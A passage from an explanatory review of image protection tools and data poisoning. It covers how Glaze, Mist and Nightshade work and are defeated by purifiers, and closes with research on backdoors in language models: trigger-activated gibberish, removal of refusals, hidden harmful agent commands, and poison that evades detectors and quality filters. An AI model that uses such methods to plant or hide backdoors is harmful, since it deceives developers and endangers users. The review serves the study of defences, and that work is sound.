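| Share protected | Unprotected pictures only | With error-minimising noise added | With BAIT pictures added |
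|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| 80% | 73.9% | 80.5% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 67.6% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| 100% | – | 61.8% | 14.4% |

Even when BAIT protected nine-tenths of the pictures, the trainer got higher accuracy by keeping them than by discarding them. Without protection, those pictures would have raised accuracy by 16.5 percentage points, from 67.6% to 84.1%. With BAIT they added 4.3 points, about a quarter of that gain, and with error-minimising noise they added 9.7 points, more than half.

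A data owner who objects to contributing to a model can use BAIT to withhold most of her pictures' value, at least from a trainer who uses no countermeasure. But if she wants to make scraping unprofitable, almost everyone else has to protect their pictures too.

Protection can work for a small group if its members control a whole category. The bird images were only a tenth of CIFAR-10, but the model failed to learn them because it had no clean birds to learn from. *Unlearnable Examples* reports a similar test in which 50 of 10,575 people protected all their face photographs. The trained model named those 50 correctly in 16 per cent of clean test photographs, compared with 86 per cent for everyone else. But it was still good at judging whether two clean photographs showed the same protected person. The other 10,525 people's photographs were enough to train a feature extractor, which is almost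 all a trainer needs to match faces by their features.

### From CIFAR-10 to the web

CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. The larger tests by Li and colleagues used flower photographs and a hundred ImageNet categories. Large image models instead learn from huge numbers of scraped pictures with captions. A caption may describe several objects, a setting and a mood, so it is not obvious which label a shared noise pattern should stand for, and results on CIFAR-10's ten fixed categories do not show this.

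The experiments also train on the same pictures many times. The 2021 tests on CIFAR-10 made 60 passes. This repetition may strengthen the noise's effect. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that with some protections, models learned useful features in the first few passes and lost them later. A trainer with billions of pictures might make only one or a few passes and stop before the noise has had its full effect. A small benchmark can't show whether that would happen, because one pass over billions of pictures involves far more training steps than 60 passes over 50,000.

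In the pretraining experiments, only the fine-tuning pictures contained the noise, and the model had learned its general features from clean ones. If scraped pictures were used in pretraining, protected files would be mixed with far more clean ones, and the results for partial protection suggest that they would do the model little harm. A larger model may favour the data owner in one respect, because adversarial training on it takes a lot of computation, although JPEG compression still takes little.

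The tests are closer to the situation of the illustrator with forty pictures. Someone who fine-tunes a model on her style may have no other examples of it, so every image in the fine-tuning set could be protected. But that person wants a generator that can produce images in her style, while these experiments measured whether a classifier could label images correctly.

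## Protected artworks tested with human judges and newer image generators

Nobody has a reliable formula for judging whether a new picture is in an illustrator's style, so the best tests of art protections rely on people to compare pictures. Three of the tools these tests cover, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, are meant to stop a trainer from fine-tuning a generator on one person's pictures. A fourth, Nightshade, is meant to damage the generator for everyone who uses it.

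### How a generator learns a style

Most people who imitate an artist start from Stable Diffusion, a family of generators whose parameters anyone can download. Its encoder compresses a picture x into a much shorter list of numbers, E(x), which a matching decoder can turn back into a picture. A second network, the denoiser, works on the compressed version. During training, a program mixes random noise n into it,

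z = √a × E(x) + √(1 − a) × n,

where a can be anything from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). The denoiser d receives z, the noise level and the picture's caption c, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts its parameters θ to reduce

average of ‖n − d_θ(z, a, c)‖².

To make a new picture, the generator starts with pure noise. The denoiser removes the noise a little at a time, guided by a caption, and the decoder turns the result into a picture.

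A trainer who wants to imitate an illustrator fine-tunes the denoiser on her pictures and adds her name to every caption. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card can be enough. The trainer usually leaves the encoder unchanged, because the denoiser has learned to work with the encoder's output.

### What Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth disturb

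Glaze targets the encoder. Suppose the illustrator has painted a lighthouse in pale watercolour. The program picks a very different style, such as thick oil paint, and uses a generator to make a version s of the same lighthouse in that style. It then looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − E(s)‖² + α × max(v(δ) − p, 0).

The first term brings the compressed watercolour close to the compressed oil painting. The second penalises visible change v(δ) above a limit p, using a measure designed to match what people notice. Both pictures show the same lighthouse, so most of the change is to the style. A generator fine-tuned on pictures altered this way is supposed to associate her name with a mixture of watercolour and oil.

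The restyled picture is necessary because a generator's encoder keeps far more information than a face recogniser's. Shan, Cryan and colleagues found that Fawkes and LowKey worked poorly on art, even when the changes were clearly visible. Those tools shift every feature at once and use much of the permitted change on shapes and positions, which an imitator is free to copy anyway.

Mist combines two targets. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, look for the δ that maximises

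w × (the denoiser's error on x + δ) − ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖,

where w sets the balance between the two. The second term pulls the compressed picture towards that of an unrelated image y, by default a dense pattern made from the word "MIST". The first term comes from an earlier method, described in *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023), and makes the picture hard for the denoiser to process.

*Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) only raises the denoiser's error. It is designed for photographs of faces, to stop people from fine-tuning a generator on somebody's photos and producing fake pictures of them. Fine-tuning changes the denoiser, so a perturbation computed against the original denoiser may stop working partway through. One version of the program therefore alternates between computing perturbations against a surrogate denoiser and fine-tuning that surrogate on the perturbed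 photographs, as a trainer would.

### How Nightshade attaches the wrong content to a word

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that a generator trained on hundreds of millions of pictures learns any one word from only a small part of them, so a few hundred bad ones could do harm. In a popular set of 600 million captioned pictures, "dragon" appears in 0.049 per cent of the captions, and over 92 per cent of nouns each appear in less than 0.04 per cent.

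To make a generator draw cats when users ask for dogs, Nightshade works as follows:

1. The program selects photographs of dogs whose captions are clearly about dogs.
2. It has a generator produce typical pictures of cats.
3. It perturbs each dog photograph until its compressed version is close to that of one of the cats.
4. The data owner publishes the perturbed photographs with their original captions.

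People see a dog with a correct caption, while the denoiser trains on the word "dog" paired with something close to the compressed representation of a cat. Ordinary dog photographs differ so much that their effects on the model's parameters partly cancel out. The poisoned images all shift the parameters in the same direction, so fewer are needed to change what the model learns.

### The makers' evaluations

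Shan, Cryan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 members of the art community and asked 151 to join a longer study. They fine-tuned generators on work by four living artists and 195 historical ones, then showed participants four imitations next to four originals and asked how well the protection had worked. With Glaze, participants rated the protection successful about 94 per cent of the time for living artists and 93 per cent for historical ones, compared with less than 5 per cent for both groups without it.

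Glaze also worked in harder tests. Protection succeeded in 92 per cent of ratings against a commercial imitation service, and in 87 per cent when only a quarter of an artist's pictures carried it. When Shan, Cryan and colleagues added noise to the protected pictures, compressed them or tried to clean up the imitations, protection still succeeded in at least 85 per cent of ratings. The adaptive training that had defeated the face-photo tools did not restore good imitations either. They think this is because a face recogniser gives either the right name or the wrong one, so weakening a perturbation can remove its effect completely, whereas even a small leftover shift may show in a generated picture.

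A rating of "successful" could mean either that the style was wrong or that the image quality was poor. Either would make an imitation less useful, but someone training a model with a better way of removing blemishes might fix the poor quality.

Mist's evaluation was much smaller and mainly used paintings by Van Gogh. Liang and Wu measured precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the originals, as measured by a computer model. With DreamBooth, a common fine-tuning method, precision was 0.88 without protection and 0.10 with Mist's default setting. After simple cropping and resizing, precision rose back to 0.72. This suggests that most of the protection was lost, although Liang and Wu call Mist the only method they tested that remains effective after cropping and resizing.

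Van Le and colleagues report that Anti-DreamBooth disrupted every fine-tuning attempt in their controlled tests on two face datasets, and usually still worked when the trainer used a different version of the generator. They did not test it on art.

Shan, Ding and colleagues tested Nightshade using an automatic classifier and ratings from 185 people. About 100 poisoned pictures made the generator produce the wrong thing for most prompts using the targeted word. Simply giving cat pictures dog captions took up to 1,000 pictures to have the same effect. With 200 poisoned pictures, the attack still succeeded at least 72 per cent of the time when the data owner and the trainer used different generators. The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy" and "husky". When the researchers poisoned 250 words with 100 pictures each, the generator's pictures became worse overall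 than a 2017 system's.

In the tests on existing generators, the trainer added only 100,000 clean pictures. At the frequency given above, about 49 of them would have "dragon" in the caption, so 100 poisoned dragons would outnumber the clean ones two to one. The result is still impressive because the generator had already learned the word from far more pictures, but an update with many millions of new pictures would be a harder test.

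For generators trained from scratch, Shan, Ding and colleagues found that the number of poisoned pictures had to equal about 2 per cent of the clean pictures related to a word. In the set of 600 million pictures, about 624,000 relate to "dragon". If the same proportion holds at that size, a data owner would need about 12,500 poisoned dragon pictures in the training set. A film studio or a large group of artists might manage this, but one illustrator could not.

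### An independent comparison by human judges

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth under the same conditions in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (ICLR 2025). They chose five historical and five contemporary artists and protected 18 pictures by each. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures, either as they were or after one of four kinds of processing, and generated pictures for ten prompts, such as "an astronaut riding a horse".

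Judges saw two pictures for the same prompt, one from a generator fine-tuned on protected art and one from a generator fine-tuned on the originals. Five judges compared each pair. Some chose the picture with the better quality and others the one closer to the artist's style. An artist's score for each question is therefore

(number of judges who preferred the picture from protected art) / (10 prompts × 5 judges).

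Perfect protection would score close to 0 per cent. At 50 per cent, judges cannot tell which generator was trained on protected pictures, so the protection has had no effect.

Glaze's makers asked a different question, but their results imply an upper limit on this score. In their study, imitation of unprotected art failed about 4 per cent of the time, and imitation of protected art succeeded about 6 per cent. If judges prefer a successful imitation to a failed one, they should choose the imitation of protected art in at most 4 + 6 = 10 per cent of cases.

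The actual score was 30 per cent before anyone tried to remove the protection. Hönig and colleagues had only used a different standard fine-tuning program from the one in the Glaze study. The unaware trainer, who follows a popular guide and has never heard of Glaze, could do the same. With the best simple processing method, the median score across the ten artists rose above 40 per cent for every tool. That method was a small variation on one that Shan, Cryan and colleagues had already tested and found ineffective.

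Hönig and colleagues also let the trainer use all four processing methods and keep the best picture for each prompt. For most artists, these pictures matched or beat imitations made by training on unprotected art. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the generator trained on unprotected art had only one attempt, but a real trainer can make several attempts and pick the best.

The judges were paid online workers rather than artists. Hönig and colleagues had approached artists, but most did not want to take part in a study that might expose weaknesses in these tools. Artists might well notice faults that other people miss. Some artists in the Glaze survey said they could tell imitations from originals on close inspection but doubted that the public could. When the concern is lost commissions, the public's judgement matters because most buyers are not artists.

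Careless judges would be a more serious problem, because random answers push the score towards 50 per cent and make a working protection look ineffective. If Glaze's true score were 10 per cent, half of all answers would have to be random to raise the measured score to 30 per cent, and three-quarters to raise it to 40 per cent. Hönig and colleagues used several checks to exclude poor answers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

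Protection varied a great deal between artists and seemed to work best for those whose style the generator could hardly imitate even from unprotected pictures. Being well known made little difference, as the best single method scored 42 per cent for historical artists and 44 per cent for contemporary ones. None of the tools lets an artist check how well her own pictures are protected, and the study included only ten artists, too few for her to predict it from the results.

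These failures were possible as soon as the tools came out, so they did not come from ageing. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the programs behind the most successful processing methods were already available, and someone could have defeated the protection on the day the illustrator posted her forty pictures in 2023.

### Learning to recognise the perturbation

Hönig and colleagues' simplest methods treat all protections alike. A trainer can also study a particular tool, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with face photographs. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used publicly available tools to produce protected pictures and trained a network on the patterns those tools leave. LightShed first detects whether a picture is protected, then estimates the perturbation and subtracts it.

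LightShed identified 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. By comparison, the filters in the Nightshade study found fewer than half the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged a tenth of the clean ones. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also works against Glaze and other tools, and that one network can recognise several kinds of perturbation. According to the University of Cambridge, where the lead researcher works, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by 2025. The project website offers LightShed's code only on request and for research, which may slow copycats but does not prevent a company from building its own version.

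However, recognising a perturbation is easier than removing it, because a detector only has to find some sign of the tool, while removal requires a good estimate of the change to every part of the picture. In a later test by a team that included one of LightShed's developers, LightShed's removal worked badly on pictures protected with Mist.

### General image models as purifiers

That test was one of eight case studies in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026). Image-to-image models alter a picture according to a written request. Pleimling and colleagues used them to remove six kinds of protection without adapting the models to any particular kind. They compared four open models released between 2022 and 2024, and also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator from 2025 on some of the hardest pictures.

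Three of the protections show how the results depend on the model. UnGANable alters face photographs so that a GAN, an older type of generator, cannot reconstruct and then manipulate the person's face. PRC is an invisible watermark that a generator adds to its own pictures. SIREN is a tracing mark for artists and other data owners. A generator fine-tuned on marked data is supposed to learn the mark and reproduce it in new pictures, so that the data owner can prove where the training data came from. SIREN does not try to stop the fine-tuning itself.

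| Processing | Faces that matched the person again | PRC watermarks still detected | Generated pictures still traced by SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain smoothing | 63% | 100% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 63% | 88% | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | 78% | 26% | 0.1% |
| FLUX (2024) | 76% | 26% | 2% |

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that newer and larger models remove protections better. The first column fits this if we compare only the oldest model with the two newest. But plain smoothing, a much older method that averages neighbouring pixels, did as well as Stable Diffusion 1.5. UnGANable was therefore already weak, and the newer models added about 15 percentage points.

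In the other two columns, Stable Diffusion XL did better than both newer models. This may be partly because it changed the pictures more, since the FLUX versions were structurally closer to the watermarked originals. Size does not explain the order either. Stable Diffusion 3, with about two billion parameters, did best on faces, ahead of Stable Diffusion XL with 6.6 billion and FLUX with 12 billion. In all three columns, every model from 2023 and 2024 did better than the one from 2022, although XL's advantage on faces was tiny.

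SIREN's failure matters to the illustrator because she has no other good way to find out whether a generator learned from her files. The mark was meant to survive fine-tuning, and it survived perfectly when the trainer used the protected pictures unchanged. After FLUX processed those pictures, however, only about one in sixty generated pictures could still be traced.

Some watermarks lasted better. VINE hides its signal in broad, gradual changes across the picture instead of fine detail. It remained detectable in 88 per cent of pictures after FLUX had regenerated them, and older purification methods removed it from even fewer. But VINE's signal was concentrated in one small part of the picture, and a trivial edit reduced detection to 7 per cent. Tree-Ring, a watermark that shapes the whole composition, remained detectable in 68 per cent of pictures even after processing with GPT-4o. Unlike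 Glaze, a watermark only has to be detectable and does not have to confuse a generator. Still, the results suggest that signals in the broad structure of a picture are harder to remove, and Pleimling and colleagues recommend further work on them.

### What the 2026 study shows about art

Only three of the eight case studies concern style imitation, and all three use Mist. In the first, a generator was fine-tuned on 19 protected Van Gogh paintings, and an automatic classifier ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for only 1 per cent of the resulting pictures. When FLUX processed the paintings before fine-tuning, this rose to 75 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for a method that other researchers had designed specifically to defeat such protections. Even then, the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4 per cent of the pictures. FLUX clearly weakened Mist, but these figures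 do not show that the imitations were good. Both Hönig and colleagues and the makers of Glaze consider such automatic measures of style unreliable.

The other two studies used human judges, but tested photographs of cats instead of art. Fifteen people compared pictures from generators trained on protected photographs with pictures from generators trained on clean ones. They preferred the clean version to LightShed's in more than 85 per cent of pairs. When GPT-4o had processed the photographs, they judged that more than 80 per cent of the resulting pictures fit the subject better than the clean version.

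However, the judges showed no significant preference for the clean version over pictures from unpurified Mist-protected photographs. Either Mist had little visible effect on the pictures of cats, or the sample was too small to detect one. Either way, the study is better evidence of the purifiers' relative quality than of how much protection they removed. The comparison by Hönig and colleagues therefore remains the better evidence on imitation of artists, although the 2026 study tested newer purifiers.

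Pleimling and colleagues also tried to strengthen the protections by including a purifier in the program that computes the perturbation. About three of 17 faces protected with UnGANable then withstood purification. Purification removed the new SIREN mark as completely as the old one. In both cases, the search for a better perturbation stalled early. These two failed attempts show that the problem is hard but do not prove that it is unsolvable.

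The results show that a trainer could overcome the protection using models from the study, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. They do not measure how well a generator from late 2026 would perform, either as the purifier or as the model that learns the style.

### Why purification works

A protective perturbation depends on a precise combination of tiny changes. The random noise added during purification disrupts that combination while leaving the lighthouse, the sea and the main colours recognisable. The generative model then fills in the detail hidden by the noise.

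The model has learned from an enormous number of ordinary pictures, so it fills in the kind of detail that usually appears in a picture of a lighthouse. That detail does not include the perturbation, because such pictures rarely contain a pattern like it, though a program that knew the exact perturbation might still find traces of it under the noise. Compressing the picture with the model's own encoder can remove more of the perturbation, because the encoder can store only the information most useful for rebuilding the picture.

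The method can also alter the artwork itself, because noise hides real brushwork as well as the perturbation, and the model may replace an unusual line with a common one. Some of GPT-4o's results showed the same subject as the source but were visibly different pictures. Such changes matter more for a distinctive illustration than for a photograph of a cat, and might explain some of the variation between artists. A better generative model can reconstruct more of an image from less information, which is a reason to expect purification to improve even though the table shows no steady trend.

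A data owner could respond with larger or broader changes that the model treats as part of the picture, but people would be more likely to notice them. Many artists might accept this, since a third of those in the Glaze survey were willing to post pictures with clearly visible changes.

### Updates and deterrence

In 2023, the makers of Glaze described the tool as a first step while artists wait for laws and court decisions, and they never promised permanent protection. They had criticised an earlier purification study because it relied on automatic measures and its method worked poorly on contemporary artists' work. Hönig and colleagues addressed both objections by using human judges and including five contemporary artists.

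Major updates to Glaze and Mist came out after the judges had finished. Hönig and colleagues found that their methods also worked against these versions. They had told the developers about their results before publication, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which is aimed at those methods. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's developers, hopes that attacks and defences will "co-evolve". Updated defences can help only with pictures that artists have not yet posted.

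Nightshade's makers argue that their defence can work even if some protected pictures lose their protection. They want to make unauthorised scraping expensive enough that trainers respect requests not to scrape, or pay for licences. A trainer who ignored such requests would have to check millions or billions of pictures. If poisoned ones got through, the trainer might have to return to an older version of the generator, because nobody has a practical way to make a large model forget selected pictures. Even perfect detection would help the data owner if the trainer discarded the detected pictures.

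LightShed weakens the last point, because a trainer who can clean a picture does not have to discard it. The argument about cost depends on figures that nobody has published. If, for example, checking one picture took a tenth of a second on a graphics processor, checking a billion would take about 28,000 processor hours. The first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 processor hours to train and cost about $600,000, so at the same price the check would add roughly $110,000. That might matter to a small company but would hardly matter to a large one, which could also reuse the cleaned collection for later models.

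Deterrence also works only if trainers know about the risk and believe it is serious. The unaware trainer in Hönig and colleagues' study would not have changed his plans. Since the deterrent effect depends on the total number of poisoned pictures, an illustrator who adds forty contributes very little to it. A trainer who decides to buy licences may well buy them from somebody else.

To test the claim, researchers could train a generator on a realistic collection of many millions of pictures, vary the share of Nightshade files, and compare the damage with the cost of finding them. Trainers could disclose what they spend on filtering, and whether they clean the pictures they detect or discard them. A group of artists could test the claim more directly by randomly protecting half of a set of similar new pictures and publishing both halves on comparable sites. If later data sets contained fewer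 of the protected pictures than the unprotected ones, trainers would be avoiding or discarding them. Download counts cannot show whether trainers have changed their behaviour, because they only reflect how many artists hope the tools work.

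## Planted poison in controlled training runs, and what cleaning removes

The hope behind Nightshade is that checking billions of files for poison will be too expensive for trainers. Everyone who trains on web data has to do this checking, because attackers can plant poisoned files there too. But trainers hold copies of the files and can inspect them before training, or again years later.

### Ways into a web-scale dataset

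Many large picture datasets are published only as lists of web addresses, with a caption for each. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that maintainers do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address.

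In 2022, about 0.7 per cent of the pictures in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned pictures, were on expired domains. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the collection for $60. The researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests to find out whether people still downloaded such datasets. They counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had done so. They also replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy mislabelled a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

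A cryptographic hash blocks this route. It is a short code computed from a file, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The maintainer publishes the hash of every picture along with its address. The user's program recomputes the hash of each downloaded file and discards any file whose hash does not match.

The hash check works whatever the attacker puts in place of the original, but it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those had their original hash. An operator who insisted on a match would have lost 62 per cent of the available pictures. A hash also can't detect that a file was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it.

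After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. Three datasets released in 2023, after the paper first appeared, included no hashes. Practice may have changed since then.

Wikipedia has a different weakness. Dataset builders use its regular snapshots of all articles instead of crawling the live site. Because the copying followed a predictable timetable, an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied. Editors might remove the edit within minutes, but it would stay in the snapshot permanently. The researchers estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5 per cent of English articles if Wikipedia had not blocked the accounts responsible. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2 per cent.

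Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to spot vandalism, so the snapshot would include only about one malicious edit in ten (2.5/24). Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors. A day's delay would remove 90 per cent of the vandalism, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute delay. Neither measure helps against an edit that editors think is correct, and both work less well for articles that few people watch.

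### Comments on ordinary web pages

Most training text for language models comes from general crawls of the web, which have no editors and no trusted original to compare with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how poisoned text could enter these crawls through the comment sections under articles and blog posts. They worked with stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and posted nothing on live sites.

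Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. The researchers replaced these comments with poisoned text and ran the pages through the published cleaning steps of Dolma 3, an open training collection. Conversion to plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that remained passed all the filters. The chance that a poisoned comment on a random page reaches the training set is therefore

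0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 per cent. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, so comments could reach about twice as many documents as all of Wikipedia. To get 250 documents into the final collection, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting, but their estimate does not account for spam controls that leave no trace in a stored page.

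### Does a larger model need more poison?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on much more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

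The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

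The planted behaviour was harmless. When a certain phrase appeared, the model was supposed to produce gibberish. The researchers chose this partly because they could measure it without any further training. Their measure was perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability that a model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger phrase meant that the text had visibly broken down.

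The backdoor did not work at any model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every size and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training text that was, and how many poisoned documents an attacker would have needed to keep the share the same as for the smallest model. The last row is for a hypothetical larger training set.

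| Model | Training text, in tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |
| Hypothetical | 15 trillion | 0.000003% | 310,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution of the poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed.

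The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, may not follow the same rule, because earlier studies found them harder to plant.

### Replications and disagreements in 2026

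Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, supported the finding for fine-tuning. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to take a hidden harmful action after a trigger, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor worked, while their share of the data showed no consistent effect. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the training set. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. Four runs on the same mixture ended with almost the same loss, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

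When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors stayed almost entirely inactive without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. An attacker who plants too many poisoned examples therefore risks exposing the backdoor in ordinary tests.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent, a model that operates a computer for its user, run an attacker's command. They poisoned only the pretraining text and then trained the models further on clean data, as a developer would. With 250 poisoned documents, the agent never ran the command at any of the three model sizes tested.

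Much larger doses did work. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text, or about 500,000 documents, the success rate was 13 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 52 per cent at 1.7 billion and 93 per cent at 4 billion. A request counted as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the largest model produced it about half the time.

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but their results at smaller doses are less consistent. With another type of trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rates were 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent for the smallest, middle and largest models, each trained on an amount of text roughly proportional to its size. Success neither stayed constant for a fixed number of poisoned documents nor rose steadily with model size. This pattern may be chance, because each figure comes from one run and repeated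 runs at the 0.1 per cent dose differed widely.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of size with a milder behaviour, a preference for one brand over its competitor. Poison at 0.1 per cent of tokens raised this preference by about 19 percentage points in raw models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may directly correct how a model answers questions about brands but have no effect on a rare command. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has compared the two behaviours in the same models. *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, reports no clear pattern. One type of backdoor worked nearly every time in its two smallest models but at most 15 per cent of the time in a model with 8 billion parameters.

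Damage to a model's general quality does depend on the share of its training text that is corrupted. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured this damage by how much worse models became at predicting clean text, and found that it grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. Adding clean text therefore reduces the general damage, but an operator cannot count on it to dilute a backdoor. An operator also cannot treat 250 documents as a safe limit for all behaviours, since some might take fewer and others clearly take far more.

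### Looking for outliers inside a model

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that nobody can detect poisoned examples without assuming something about the data or the attack. For instance, if one camera put a white square in the corner of every picture it took, the data alone would not be enough to determine whether the square was an attacker's trigger.

A common assumption is that poisoned examples look different inside a trained model, even when they look normal to people. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a well-known method built on it, called spectral signatures. For pictures labelled "bird", it works roughly as follows:

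1. The operator trains a model on the suspect data.
2. A program records the feature vector h that the model computes for each "bird" picture, and calculates the average vector m.
3. The program finds v, the direction in which these vectors vary most.
4. Each picture gets the score (v · (h − m))², which is high if the picture lies far from the average in that direction.
5. The operator removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

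Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 "bird" pictures show cars with a white square. The square is the only reason to call them birds, so the model learns to react strongly to it. Along v, the real birds might lie between −2 and 2 and the cars at about 10. The average of all 5,000 pictures is then 0.5, so the cars score about 90 and the birds at most about 6.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that many existing attacks leave such a gap. They then designed poison whose internal features stay mixed with those of clean examples. The backdoors still worked, and detectors that relied on the gap performed poorly. In the bird example, if the cars were at about 1 instead of 10, they would score less than 1, which is lower than many real birds.

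Similar detectors for text can fail even more clearly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a collection of mathematics problems. It tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poison, which resembled ordinary exercises. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) used pictures and text, and found that when the trigger was an everyday word, clean and poisoned examples overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them well.

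Another filter looks for words that nearly always occur with the same label. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that the filter works only for text classification, because a generative model's training text has no labels.

A detector trained on known poison can do much better, as LightShed did with Nightshade pictures. But LightShed's developers could run Nightshade themselves, and attackers do not usually publish their tools.

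### Removing duplicates and low-quality text

Deduplication removes repeated documents, usually to save computation and stop a model from memorising them. A program computes a code for each document, groups those with identical or very similar codes, and keeps one from each group. If an attacker posts the same poisoned page many times, deduplication should remove most of the copies.

In the tests by Graf and colleagues, deduplication did not affect how much poison survived. It compared whole documents, and a poisoned comment was only a small part of each page, so two pages with the same comment would still look different. Comparing individual paragraphs might catch repeated comments, but not ones that make the same claim in different words.

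Quality filters apply simple rules about length, repetition and symbols, check the language, and then use a classifier to score how well written a page is. In the same tests, 28.8 per cent of pages with poisoned comments passed the simple rules, 40.4 per cent of those passed the language check, and 47.1 per cent of the remainder passed the quality score. Together the filters removed about 94 per cent of the poisoned pages, but they also removed about 93 per cent of the same kind of pages with their original comments. The filters were mostly rejecting poor pages, whether or not anybody had poisoned them. An attacker can also run these filters on a text before posting it, because Dolma 3's developers published them.

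Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. A faithful rewrite keeps a page's meaning, including any false claims.

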